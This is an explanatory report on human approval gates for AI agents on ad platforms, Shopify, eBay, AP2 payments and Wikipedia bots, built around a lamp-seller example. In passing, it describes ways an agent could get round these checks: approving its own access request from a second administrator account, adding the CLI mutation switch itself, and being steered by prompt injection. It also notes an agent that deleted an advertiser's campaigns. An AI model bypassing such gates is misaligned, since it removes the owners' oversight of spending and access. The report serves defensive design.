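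The lamp seller's two requests would go much as they did on Meta. For the new $200 campaign, the agent would create a paused campaign and a paused line item, and `activate_campaign` and `activate_line_item` would then start them. For the increase from $50 to $500, the agent would call `update_line_item`. X describes no pause for changes to a line item already running.

Rijo says the paused state preserves a human checkpoint and that activation requires "a deliberate human step." Careful advertisers will use it that way, but X's promise doesn't require a human to take that step, and the agent has both activation tools. If the seller types "launch a campaign at $200 a day", the agent could reasonably take that as an explicit instruction to activate whatever it builds, including a line item with the wrong budget.

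Rijo also places X between Google and Amazon, whose advertising servers launched read-only, and Meta, whose server could change accounts from the first day. That is a fair description of what agents could do at launch, but it makes X sound more cautious than Meta. Meta's create tools also leave everything they create paused, and Meta at least tells advertisers to expect a confirmation before activation.

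X is clearer than Meta about which tools can restart paused ads. According to X, `activate_line_item` is the only way to make a paused line item eligible to spend again. If the seller's client can require confirmation for particular tools, requiring it for that one would cover every restart of a line item. Meta's tool list doesn't make clear whether the general update tool can also reactivate a paused ad set. If it can, a client that requires confirmation only for the activation tool would miss some activations.

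X's permissions are coarse, though. The "ads.read" scope lets an agent read and analyse campaigns, and "ads.write" lets it change them. No scope lets an agent draft campaigns without also letting it start them, though a cautious advertiser would probably want one. If the advertiser leaves out "ads.write", any attempt by the agent to change something fails with an authorisation error.

The usual setup tends to give the agent broad, lasting access. Claude Code requests all the scopes that X's server advertises unless the user edits a settings file, and Grok's website fills in a list of scopes that the user has to cut down. X also tells users always to include "offline.access", which lets the client renew its access without a new sign-in. Without it, access lapses after about two hours. That is inconvenient for someone managing campaigns all day, but it might suit an advertiser who wants an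 agent for one afternoon and doesn't want it to keep access afterward.

### The account bans of early 2026

Before Meta's official server existed, many advertisers worried more about losing their accounts than about an agent setting the wrong budget. In about March 2026, some began to report that Meta had shut down their ad accounts after they connected Claude or other AI tools. Jon Loomer's *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More* mentions one advertiser who reported losing 17 ad accounts. Some advertisers apparently got their accounts back and others did not. Loomer doubted that Meta had intended the shutdowns, guessed that its systems had not accounted for the volume of API calls from AI tools, and told readers to stop using the tools until Meta clarified its position.

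Meta launched the connectors less than two months later. Jon Loomer wrote "Talk about whiplash" in *Meta Ads AI Connectors, App Usage Drops, and More* and asked what had happened to the banned advertisers. Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third-party AI tools* reported that some advertising executives blamed Claude Code for permanent bans but that nobody had officially confirmed a link.

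Meta's Business Help Center, as Bello quotes it, now tells advertisers that it is safe to connect an account through the ads MCP server and "unlikely that an account would be banned simply for using it." This assurance doesn't explain the earlier bans, which came before the server launched. It also covers only using the server, so an agent could still get an account banned by what it does there. The ban notices cite "an automation that doesn't follow our rules" and Meta's Advertising Standards on Account Integrity, but they don't identify the tool, app or request that led to the ban.

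The reports seem to support approval gates, because nobody was approving what the agents did. GoMarble's *Will connecting AI tools to Meta ads get you banned in 2026?* describes a typical case in which an advertiser let an agent upload ads in bulk or move budgets overnight, with no human review, and found the business account permanently disabled the next morning. In the best-known case, a Reddit user gave Claude Code write access to Meta's API and lost every campaign, along with the account's custom audiences and its record of visitors' behaviour.

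But agents running overnight also send requests in patterns that no human would produce. Bello suggests four possible causes of bans: apps that Meta had never reviewed, changes made faster than a person could make them, AI-generated images without the required label, and agents that retried repeatedly after an error. Supermetrics, another company that sells connections to ad platforms, argues that detection systems respond to the pattern of requests and not to the user's intent. These companies know the advertising systems well, but they profit if advertisers decide they need a better connector. Bello also admits to inferring the causes by elimination, because Meta's notices don't name them.

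Separating the effect of missing approval from that of odd request patterns would require data on agents that worked slowly without approval and agents that sent bursts of changes a person had approved. The published reports describe neither group. They also give no count of the advertisers who connected agents in early 2026 and kept their accounts. Those advertisers are much less likely to post about their experience than someone who lost 17 accounts.

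Bello gives the example of an agent launching a hundred campaigns in two minutes. If the advertiser took ten seconds to approve each one, the launches would take about 17 minutes, and Meta might no longer see anything strange. But a delay between requests would have the same effect without a person, and if the advertiser approved all hundred campaigns with one click, Meta would see the same burst as before. Approval also wouldn't stop a retry loop if the agent may keep resending a change that a person has already approved. And if Loomer was right that the volume of calls caused the bans, requests to read data would count too, and an approval gate normally lets those through without review.

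Approval would do more to prevent bans if the advertisements themselves caused them. Under Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, an advertiser's behaviour can lead to restrictions on a business account and its assets. Bello describes a process in which ads that break the rules earn strikes, and strikes lead to restrictions before a ban. A person who reviews paused ads could catch a forbidden claim or an unlabelled AI image before activating them.

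An advertiser worried about a ban should probably limit how fast the agent sends requests and make it wait after an error, whether or not a person approves each change. If Meta restricts the account anyway, the advertiser can ask for a review in Meta's Account Quality tool. Bello recommends switching the agent off first, since an agent still running may set off the same alarm during the appeal.

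## Google Ads: a second administrator approves access changes

Google introduced multi-party approval in Google Ads in February 2026 to prevent intruders from taking over accounts and locking out their owners. An administrator now needs a second administrator's approval to add a user, remove one or change a user's access level. Changes to bids and budgets don't require this approval. The system checks only that a second account approved the change, and software can operate that account, so the approval doesn't guarantee that a person reviewed it.

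### Why Google added a two-person rule

Without a second administrator's approval, a thief with one administrator's login can take over an account by adding an administrator of their own and removing everyone else. JumpFly's *Google Ads Is Tightening Account Security* (2026), a post by an advertising agency, describes a hacker who got in and locked the advertiser out in less than seven minutes. Search Engine World's *Google Ads Introduces Multi-Party Approval To Address Mass Adwords Hacking* quotes another agency, which lost almost a third of its clients and needed six months to begin recovering from an attack that took under a minute.

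When a second administrator must approve access changes, a thief has to hijack two administrators' accounts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Multi-Party Approval Aims To Stop Hijacking Ads Accounts* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account has three administrators and each login has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that thieves get at least one login is about 3%. If the thefts are independent, the chance that they get at least two is about 0.03%, or a hundredth of that. Real thefts are often not independent, because one phishing email can go to a whole office. If one theft in ten also yields a second login, the chance that thieves get at least two is about 0.3%, still only a tenth of the chance that they get at least one.

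The same rule can restrain an agent. Suppose a prompt injection leads the lamp seller's advertising agent to invite a stranger as an administrator. The agent's permissions may allow it to send the invitation, but if Google's server holds the request, the stranger gets no access until a second administrator approves it. Adegbola notes in *Google Ads tightens access control with multi-party approval* that a second approval can catch accidental changes as well as malicious ones.

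### A request to add a user

Suppose the seller's business has three administrators: the seller, a business partner and a marketing manager. The manager wants to give a freelancer access to the account.

1. The manager enters the freelancer's email address and access level. Google opens a review instead of sending the invitation.
2. Google notifies all eligible administrators in the account's hierarchy, which can include a manager account above it. (Agencies use manager accounts to run many clients' accounts from one place.) Those closest to the requester get a notification for each request, and the others get a combined digest.
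3. The seller opens the "Access and security" page and selects "Review request".
4. The seller approves or denies the request.
5. If the seller approves, the invitation goes out, and the freelancer still has to accept it.

Step 2 is easy to miss because Google sends no emails about these requests. The notification appears only inside Google Ads, so a business partner who signs in once a month could overlook it.

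The decision is fairly easy. PPC Land describes a screenshot of a removal request from July 2026, which names the user, the advertising account and the user's current access level, and has a space for a justification that "will be seen by approvers." For an invitation, the record described in Google's *MultiPartyAuthReview* (2026) includes the requester's email address, the justification and the details of the invitation. The seller has to decide whether they know this freelancer and whether the access level is reasonable, which is much easier than checking 4,000 prices. Access changes are also rare, so the seller is less likely to start approving them by reflex.

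The justification is weak evidence, though, because the requester writes it. A thief who has the manager's login can type "freelancer for the spring campaign" as easily as the manager can. If the seller has any doubt, they should phone the manager.

If the seller approves the request, Google marks it "Complete", makes the change and notifies the manager. If the seller refuses, Google marks it "Denied" and blocks the change. The manager can also revoke the request while it is pending. If nobody responds within 20 days, the request becomes "Expired" and Google rejects it. Google therefore treats silence as refusal, whereas Amazon treats a brand owner's silence as consent to its listing corrections. Google's rule is safer against hijackers, but the freelancer could miss the whole campaign because nobody looked at the notifications.

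Google also partly guards against changes made between the request and the approval. If someone modifies or deletes the request's target after the review opens, an approval sent through the API can fail with an error marking the request as stale.

### Which actions the gate covers

Google's help page and its newer developer guide list the same three actions that need approval: adding a user, removing a user and changing a user's access level. Google says other actions may need approval as security needs change.

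JumpFly reported in September 2026 that the list had already grown to include certain billing changes and linking an existing account to a manager account. The agency has some first-hand evidence about links, because it learned more about how approvals work while investigating why its own link requests weren't reaching a client. The billing claim is less certain. Google separately requires some advertisers to use a passkey (a sign-in credential tied to a trusted device and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN) for billing changes, and the agency may have merged the two lists. Google's developer guide mentions neither addition, so a seller shouldn't rely on a second administrator to stop a fraudulent link or a change of payment card.

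Common Thread Collective's *Google Ads Multi-Party Approval Is Live July 27* (2026), a post by another agency, explains that changes to bids, budgets, creative and targeting don't need a second administrator's approval. An AI agent with the right permissions can therefore raise a campaign's budget from $50 to $500 a day on its own. A thief with one stolen login can likewise start spending the owner's money at once. The approval requirement mostly protects the owner's ability to get back into the account and stop the spending, so it addresses account-level harm but does little about operational harm.

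Requiring a second administrator's approval can also slow the seller down. If the seller learns that someone has stolen the manager's login, they can't remove that user until another administrator approves. Google's guide doesn't specify whether the administrator facing removal can deny the request. If so, the thief could use the stolen login to block the removal.

### Requests that come from software

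According to Google's help page as of April 2026, "API users" were exempt from the approval process. This was a serious gap because an agent or thief with suitable API access could apparently have made, with a single call, a change that required a colleague's approval on the website.

The gap has since narrowed. On 24 June 2026, Google released version 24.2 of the Google Ads API, which added multi-party approval as a beta feature. Google also made the feature available in three older versions. According to Google's announcement, as reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, the feature secures user invitations and access-level updates "by requiring a second administrator to approve the changes." According to the developer guide as of December, the API supports approval for all three access changes. The guide lists no exemption.

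Common Thread Collective still described API users as exempt on 24 July, a month after the release. It may have relied on the older help page, or Google may have extended approval to API requests gradually. Google's release notes don't give the date the exemption ended. But the sample code in Google's *Manage User Access Invitations* handles both an invitation that goes out and a request that triggers a review, in which case it reports the review and tells the user to ask a second administrator. Google would have little reason to handle the second case if API requests never triggered a review.

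### A second account is not always a second person

The June release also lets software approve requests. A program can retrieve pending reviews and submit up to 100 decisions in a single call. It must use the credentials of an authorised user other than the requester, typically a second administrator. Google refers developers to a sample script that fetches pending reviews and approves them.

If the seller, tired of notifications, gives an agent access to both the manager's account and their own, the agent could send an invitation from the manager's account and approve it from the seller's. This would satisfy Google's rule because two different accounts took part, even though no person had looked at the request. It would also remove most of the protection against theft, because a thief could get both sets of credentials by breaking into the one computer that stores them.

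This would be hard to detect afterward from Google's review record alone. The record includes the requester's email address and the approval time, but it has no field for who approved the request or whether they used the website or the API. An approval four seconds after the request would be suspicious, but one that a program made after waiting an hour would look much like a busy colleague's.

PPC Land reports that from 5 August 2026 Google began to require a passkey when a user generates a new refresh token through the API's sign-in process. (A refresh token lets a program renew its access without asking the user to sign in again.) The passkey is decent evidence that someone was present when the program got its access, but that might be months before the program approves anything. Existing tokens keep working, and the requirement doesn't apply to service accounts, which are identities for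 programs.

To show that a person agreed to a particular invitation, Google would have to ask for a passkey at the moment of approval and stop accepting approvals from stored credentials. Even this would only show that someone unlocked a device, not that they read the request.

Google is also testing a way to limit which applications can make the most sensitive API calls. PinMeTo's *Google Ads API pilots secure access for manager accounts* describes an opt-in pilot, announced on 3 August, in which the owner of a top-level manager account lists the permitted applications. This could block an unknown application, but a listed one could still hold two administrators' credentials. For now, a business that wants an independent second approval should give an agent access to at most one administrator's account.

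### Accounts with too few administrators

A two-person rule can leave a business with only one administrator unable to change access. In May 2026, according to PPC Land, the sole administrator of an account tried to promote another user to administrator and found that the change needed another administrator's approval. Nobody could approve it, because the account would have no second administrator until the promotion went through.

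JumpFly describes a similar case in which a client's second administrator had left the company and nobody could get into that person's email account. The client spent three weeks filling out forms for Google's support staff, who cannot approve or deny a request on an advertiser's behalf. JumpFly then discovered, more or less by accident, that it could approve the request itself because its manager account was linked to the client's. According to JumpFly, Google's support staff had never suggested this.

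A sole owner of a Google Ads account now seems able to add a colleague without anyone's approval. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Won't Let Free Email Accounts Take Sensitive Actions* (2026) quotes a Google FAQ from August, under which inviting a user requires approval if the account has "3 or more active administrators." The agency Common Thread Collective puts the threshold at more than three, but Google's own wording is the better guide. The agency also reports that Google pauses the approval feature when an account drops to one administrator.

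Because of the threshold, an account with two administrators apparently gets no protection from the approval requirement, so one stolen login may still be enough to take it over. Small businesses are the most likely to be in this position. An account with three administrators could still be unable to get changes approved if two of them have left the company, depending on what Google means by "active".

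JumpFly recommends at least two administrators from the company, and preferably three, each with their own login. Three is clearly better because it meets Google's threshold for requiring a second approval and lets one administrator be away without blocking every request. An agency can also serve as the second approver, but this gives it some power over its client. If the agency is the only other approver, the client may need its consent to remove an agency employee from the account.

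### Whether hijackings have fallen

Google's documentation for the feature gives no figures on hijackings before or after February 2026. The case for requiring a second administrator's approval is based on victims' accounts and the reasonable argument that two logins are harder to steal than one.

A fall in hijackings after the gate took effect could be due to other changes Google made. It began requiring passkeys for sensitive actions in July, and by August it was testing a ban on such actions by administrators with free email addresses. A better test than a before-and-after count would compare how the hijacking rate changed in accounts with two administrators, where the gate is apparently off, and in accounts with three. The test should compare changes in the rate, not the rates themselves, because larger businesses probably have more administrators and may attract more thieves.

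### What Google's MCP server lets an agent change

As of October 2026, Google describes its ads MCP server as read-only, with one tool for listing the accounts a user can access, one for retrieving data such as budgets and campaign performance, and one for looking up which data fields are available. An agent that has only these tools can't invite a user or raise a budget. On Meta's server, the account owner may have to set a rule to get the same restriction.

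The MCP server is read-only, but Google suggests pairing it with its Developer Assistant, a plugin for coding agents that can write scripts to change an account. If the seller's agent runs such a script with suitable credentials, the change goes through the Google Ads API, where the server's read-only limit doesn't apply.

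## Shopify and eBay: review of store edits, prices and orders

Shopify, whose software runs millions of online stores, is much stricter with its own assistant than with other companies' agents. Sidekick, the assistant in Shopify's admin pages, cannot change a store until the merchant approves, but an outside agent with write access can make changes without approval unless its client asks for it first. When a shopper's agent places an order, Shopify wants the shopper to approve it, while eBay bans such agents unless they have eBay's permission.

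### What Sidekick shows the merchant

If the lamp seller's shop runs on Shopify, the seller can ask the Sidekick assistant for a better product description. Sidekick writes the text in the chat, and the seller clicks Apply to put it in the store. According to Shopify's *Getting started with Sidekick*, Sidekick is "never allowed to make changes to your shop without your approval". Amazon's Seller Assistant can apparently run workflows on standing permission, but Shopify's guide describes no setting for approving Sidekick's changes in advance.

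Shopify's promise of seller approval also covers work the seller didn't ask for. Shopify's *Sidekick Pulse* describes up to five suggested actions on the admin home page. If the seller selects one, Sidekick builds a to-do list, and the seller approves each change before it takes effect. Longer tasks can run in the background after the seller closes the chat, and Shopify's *Sidekick* explains that the seller gets a notification when the work is ready for review. It isn't clear what counts as one change in a bulk edit. If new prices for 4,000 lamps count as one change, the seller may be approving a summary rather than the individual prices.

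Discounts and order changes made through other companies' apps arrive as drafts. With the discount app Abra, Sidekick fills in a promotion form, which the merchant can edit before publishing it in Abra. Order Editing, an app for changing customers' orders, opens a form that the merchant can discard before saving. These forms are fairly easy to review because the merchant sees the details in the app's usual fields instead of a chatbot's description.

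An earlier guide, Shopify's *Sidekick capabilities*, describes purple highlighting on fields that Sidekick filled in, and tells merchants to save theme changes themselves. The highlighting doesn't show what a field contained before, so a merchant who has forgotten that a lamp used to cost $44.90 may not realize that a highlighted $39.90 is a price cut.

The seller can discard a change before applying it, but undoing it afterward is harder. Shopify's guide mentions no undo button, so the seller apparently has to restore the old values by hand. Shopify's activity log can help the seller see what changed. But Shopify tells merchants that log entries coinciding with their own recent actions, "such as bulk edits", are normal and need no response, which would include a bad bulk edit the seller approved an hour ago.

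### What an outside agent can change

In May 2026 Shopify launched apps that connect a store to ChatGPT and Claude. Shopifreaks' *Shopify launches ChatGPT and Claude connector apps* (2026) reported that merchants could use them to look up orders and update prices. Shopify now has an app for Perplexity too, and an agent on the merchant's computer can connect to the store through the Shopify CLI, a program that takes typed commands.

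Shopify warns that some connected AI tools can update listings, change prices and modify store settings. It asks the merchant to approve the connection and the level of access, but it "doesn't review or approve actions that connected AI tools take on your behalf", and the merchant is responsible for any mistakes. Any approval step for individual changes therefore has to come from the tool, and Shopify advises merchants to find out before setup whether the tool asks for confirmation before making a change.

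If an agent needs more access, Shopify asks the merchant to authorise it, but the merchant can't reduce that access later without uninstalling the app. A seller who grants write access for one afternoon of repricing will probably leave it in place. Staff permissions are a better limit, because an agent can't do anything that its user can't. For example, an employee who can view products but not edit them can ask an agent about the catalogue without any risk that it will change prices.

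Shopify's *store execute* describes a CLI command that reads or changes a store's data. The command blocks changes, which the API calls mutations, unless the user adds `--allow-mutations`. Shopify's *store bulk execute* describes the same requirement for bulk operations, which could let an agent send all 4,000 prices at once.

This switch helps prevent accidental changes when an agent is only trying to read data. It doesn't require a person's approval, because the agent can add the switch itself. The seller could set the client to ask about any command that contains `--allow-mutations`, but the CLI also accepts the setting as an environment variable (a value stored in the computer's session). If that variable is set, a command can apparently change the store without containing the switch. It would be safer for the client to ask about every use of either command.

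Coding agents can get Shopify's documentation and commands through the Shopify AI Toolkit, which Shopify describes as running store tasks "with you choosing when to execute them". Fudge's *Shopify AI Toolkit*, a software vendor's post, says the toolkit tells the assistant to show the command, the target, the data and the effects, and then wait for confirmation. Those are the right things to show, but this gate is only an instruction to the model, which is the weakest kind of gate. Fudge also notes that the CLI has no single process for drafting, reviewing and reversing every kind of change. An edit to a published product can reach shoppers immediately, whereas a theme uploaded as unpublished stays hidden.

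Shopify is stricter with app developers. It limits changes made with two other commands, `app execute` and `app bulk execute`, to development stores "to prevent accidental damage to production data". This limit works even if nobody is paying attention, but an agent that can run commands may be able to use `store execute` instead.

### A bulk price edit in 3Dsellers

Some listing tools have a better approval screen than the platforms do. One is 3Dsellers, which online sellers use to manage their listings. Santiago's *Edit Prices in Bulk with AI Suggestions* describes how it reprices many listings at once. The seller selects the listings, opens the bulk price editor and chooses "Set price to AI suggested price". The tool then suggests prices based on the last 30 days of sales data and on market trends, excluding shipping. On an approval page, the seller can compare each suggested price with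 the original, open the analysis behind it, and approve or reject the suggestion.

The seller can also tell the tool to keep its suggestions between a floor price and a ceiling price. Here is how an edit of three lamps might go, with invented figures:

| Listing | Original price | AI suggested price | Floor and ceiling | Seller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | $49.90 | $51.99 | $42 and $60 | Approve |
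| Clip-on lamp | $18.50 | $17.99 | $15 and $25 | Approve |
| Standing lamp | $129.00 | $99.99 | Not set | Reject |

The seller's price for the bulky standing lamp includes $30 of shipping, while rivals charge about $100 and add shipping at checkout. If the tool ignores shipping when it compares prices, the seller looks badly overpriced, and the tool suggests a cut to $99.99, which is less than rivals' customers pay in total. If the lamp costs the seller $110 including delivery, each sale at that price would lose about $10. The seller knows how the shop handles shipping, so they have a good chance of spotting the mistake when they see the current and suggested prices side by side.

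3Dsellers also has a "Skip AI approvals" option, which applies the suggestions immediately. If the seller had used it, all three prices would have gone live. The price floor and ceiling still work, but only if the seller has turned them on and already set both on the listing. Santiago warns that without them the AI can't keep its suggestion within a range. The standing lamp has neither, so nothing in the tool would have stopped the cut. With a floor of $115, the seller would still have made at least $5 on each sale.

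As with Amazon's price limits, mistakes within the range still get through, and they can be expensive. Suppose 300 desk lamp listings each sell two units a day, and a misreading of the market cuts all their prices from $49.90 to the $42 floor. If sales stay the same, the seller loses about $4,700 a day in profit. With approval off, the seller has to catch the mistake by noticing the drop in revenue, unless the marketplace has its own check.

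Santiago recommends starting with approvals on, to learn how the AI behaves, and gradually turning them off. This is sensible for frequent errors, which the seller will see early, but much less reassuring for rare ones. If one suggestion in 500 is badly wrong, a seller who checks 100 has about an 82% chance of seeing no bad ones. I expect many sellers to turn approvals off after about that many checks.

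### eBay's rule on agents that place orders

When an agent places orders, it works for a shopper instead of the seller, and the shop is the third-party platform. A mistaken order can cost the shopper money and leave the seller with a return to process.

eBay's user agreement banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using the site well before AI agents could shop, unless eBay had given "prior express permission". Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* sets that wording beside the 2026 version, which adds three examples of what the ban includes: "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (bots run by a large language model) and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* gives the effective date as 20 February 2026.

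The clause requires eBay's permission rather than human review, although its last phrase mentions review. An agent that shows the shopper the total and waits for a yes is still an LLM-driven bot, so eBay's terms ban it unless eBay has permitted it. eBay could presumably also permit an agent to order without review. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* names OpenAI as a company with permission, since eBay was a launch partner for its Operator agent in early 2025. The rule therefore prevents unreviewed orders mostly by keeping agents out, including those whose users review every order.

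eBay also lists blocked bots in its robots.txt file, where websites tell automated visitors which pages they may use. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reports that the file blocks several AI companies by name, including Perplexity. But a bot can ignore robots.txt, and a browser agent in the shopper's own session may look just like the shopper. The user agreement gives eBay a contract to enforce against the shopper, provided it can detect the agent. eBay's response to the coverage, in E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping*, began by noting that it updates the agreement periodically, so a developer should check the current text before relying on February's.

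### Shopify's rule on automated checkout

Shopify started with a similar rule but has since opened its checkout to agents. In July 2025 it added a comment to its stores' robots.txt files that began "Checkouts are for humans" and prohibited "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". The comment told legitimate developers to use Shopify's official Checkout Kit. Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) and Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) give the same wording. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* inserts the word "human" before "review step", but correctly warns that such rules aren't legally binding.

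By May 2026 Shopify had begun publishing a file called agents.md on every store, with instructions for agents on buying things. An early copy, Standards Manual's *Agent Instructions*, covers searching, filling a cart and paying. It includes the rule "Checkout requires human approval" and forbids agents to complete payment "without explicit buyer consent". A later copy, Missouri Botanical Garden's *Agent Instructions*, has a fallback for agents that can't get approval at the moment of payment. They should install Shopify's Shop skill, a set of instructions for agents, and send the purchase through Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Shopify describes that route as buyer-approved too, so the fallback still requires approval but changes where it happens.

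On 28 September 2026 Shopify extended checkout to agents working in a shopper's browser. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* lists three new tools, which read a checkout, change it, and place the order once the buyer has authorised it. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, also reports that the buyer must confirm first. According to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026), merchants didn't have to turn the feature on, and Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn it off.

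In *Guide to llms.txt and agents.md for eCommerce in 2027*, Shero checked the default file on the Allbirds store on 1 December and found that it still required the buyer's authorisation before any order. But a merchant can replace the whole file and could carelessly leave this rule out.

Shopify's technical checks mostly concern the agent's identity. *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* announces the strictest rate limits for agents that don't sign their requests. A signature identifies the agent's operator but doesn't show that a shopper agreed to anything. Shopify also controls which agents may complete a purchase when they connect to its server instead of using a browser. A developer who asked on Shopify's forum *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?* had found no public way to apply for this permission.

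An agent with that permission calls `complete_checkout` to submit payment and place the order. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* explains that the server may return "requires_escalation", in which case the agent has to send the buyer to the merchant's own checkout page to finish. This ensures that the buyer completes the order, at least if the agent can't operate a browser. In other cases, Shopify seems to rely on the agent to have asked for the buyer's approval. The checkout data can include a field called `buyer.consent`, but it covers things like analytics and marketing emails, so a shop can't use it to confirm that the buyer approved an order.

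### Signed approval of a basket

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give shops and payment companies better evidence than the agent's word that a shopper has authorized a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. The protocol uses two signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for that basket. The shopper approves both on a "trusted surface", an approval screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model.

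Zinc's *What is AP2* gives the example of a basket with three items that costs $47.89. Under version 0.2, the purchase would go like this:

1. The merchant writes out the checkout, with its items and total, and signs it.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which shows the shopper the basket.
3. The shopper approves, and the trusted surface returns the signed mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, which is a short code calculated from its contents.
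4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the shopper's payment details and receives a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the merchant that credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed, and then takes payment.

If the agent swaps an item after step 3 and the total rises to $67.89, the new checkout has a different hash, and the merchant must reject the mandate. The same technique would work for the lamp seller's bulk price update.

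The signature is limited evidence that the shopper approved the purchase. AP2 lets the verifier rely on either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers, so in some cases the agent's provider vouches for the shopper. The same company may also run both the agent and the approval screen, and a shopper can sign for a basket without reading it.

### Signed limits for a later purchase

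Shoppers can also use AP2 when they won't be there to approve the final basket. In an example from Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol*, a shopper signs an instruction to buy limited-edition sneakers as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, if they cost less than €250. Worldline calls this instruction an Intent Mandate, a term from an earlier version of AP2. In version 0.2, the shopper approves "open" mandates, which contain the limits and a public key that identifies the agent.

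Suppose the sneakers go on sale at €240. The agent assembles the basket, signs the final mandates with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the basket against the shopper's limits, and the payment company checks the payment against them. At €260 the purchase would fail, even if the agent were sure the shopper would still want the sneakers.

The mandate is a standing permission, but it is far narrower than write access to a shop. AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows. Its main weakness is that the merchant can enforce only the limits the shopper set, so if the mandate doesn't mention a size, a €240 pair in the wrong size passes every check.

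The agent might also buy two pairs. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt ended in a rejection. It makes the shopping agent responsible for enforcing this rule, even though that agent is the only participant the protocol is designed to treat as possibly hostile. A payment company could enforce the rule more reliably by keeping a record of used mandates.

AP2 was still under development in late 2026. Shero reports that in April Google handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. AP2 states that standardisation will continue in two of the alliance's working groups, on agentic authentication and payments. The protocol is compatible with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Shopify stores already use for agents' orders. But the instructions on the Standards Manual and Missouri Botanical Garden stores ask agents only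 for the buyer's approval and don't mention a signed mandate to prove it.

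## Wikipedia: approval of a bot before it edits in bulk

Wikipedia has had software editing its pages in bulk since 2002, long before Shopify and eBay wrote their rules for AI agents in the past two years. Most of these programs, called bots, are simple scripts with no language model. Volunteers approve each new task after reading a description of it and checking a short trial. The bot may then make many thousands of edits that no approver looks at beforehand. This process seems to suit narrow, repetitive jobs, but it suits AI agents that choose their own work much less well. The best-known agent that editors caught in 2026 had never applied for approval.

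### From request to decision

Under the English Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, a bot needs approval for each task that involves logged actions, such as editing pages or creating accounts. The main exceptions are a few test edits in a sandbox and edits to the user pages of the operator, the person running the bot. The operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Anyone may comment on the request. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with programming experience whom the community has accepted for the role, then considers it.

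If the request looks sound, a member of the group usually approves a short trial. The policy sets no standard trial size. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, and other editors can comment on the results. The group may then approve the task, extend the trial or decline the request. Operators sometimes withdraw their requests, and the group may close stale ones as expired. Simple, uncontroversial tasks can skip the trial, especially when the group already trusts the operator.

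In March 2024 the group refused a request as "too vague and open-ended". On the request page, *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot* (2024), an editor called Pppery objected that the operator had already run the bot without approval and that it had left several articles with no category. Primefac, who was handling the request, denied it about three hours later.

Figures on requests and outcomes are scarce. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, listed seven bots or bot tasks approved in one week of June 2009. One was LaraBot, which warned editors who created unreferenced biographies of living people. The list doesn't show how many requests failed, and one week in 2009 is a poor guide to the current approval rate.

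A failed request doesn't always mean that the group stopped a harmful bot. In *Approving Automation*, Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied requests on Wikidata, a sister project with its own approval process. They found that the community sometimes held back bots it urgently needed because editors couldn't agree on how to implement them.

### Why the group can approve a class of edits

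Approval of a bot is a standing permission, like the one a user gives an agent at sign-in, but much narrower. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need a new approval to remove deleted files. Other people also judge the bot before its operator can run it, whereas the lamp seller decides alone whether to trust an agent.

After approval, the community can still see what the bot does and reverse it. The bot edits from its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", so one public log holds its whole history. Editors can compare each edit with the previous version and restore the old text. By convention, bots make at most 20 edits a minute unless the group has explicitly approved a higher rate. All but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. The operator must repair any damage. Many bots have a stop button, administrators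 can block a bot that breaks its terms, and the community can re-examine an approval and revoke it.

An approved bot normally gets a "bot" flag, which by default hides its edits from the page where editors watch recent changes. The edits remain in the log, but fewer people are likely to notice a mistake on the day it happens.

Some tasks are too risky to approve as a class. Unsupervised bots generally shouldn't correct spelling, for example, because nobody can anticipate every case in which an apparent mistake is right, such as a misspelling in a quotation that may be deliberate. The group can make an exception if the operator shows in advance that there will be no false positives, perhaps by listing every change. The community can also accept a certain error rate, as it does for bots that undo vandalism. Before a bot adds sensitive categories to articles, a person should check the list of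 articles it might affect.

The policy is even stricter for bots with administrator rights, which can do much more damage. The operator must already be an administrator, so nobody can use a bot to gain powers they lack. Where practical, the operator can test the bot "dry", without giving it those rights. A shop could do the same by having an agent write its new prices to a file before giving the agent write access to the shop's system.

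### One task: replacing AMP links

Two operators have each tried to automate the small job of replacing links to AMP pages in Wikipedia citations with links to the original pages. AMP pages are versions of web pages built to load quickly on phones.

EpicPupper filed the first request, *Bots/Requests for approval/DoggoBot 10* (2023), on 2 March 2023. The bot would run weekly, without supervision, and use an outside service to find the original address behind each AMP link. EpicPupper expected it to affect hundreds of thousands of pages. Six days later Primefac approved a trial of 50 edits and asked for a link to the results. EpicPupper reported on 30 March that the work might take some time, and on 31 December Primefac asked whether the trial was still under way. The approval requirement had kept an untested bot from editing a very large number of pages, but the AMP links also remained.

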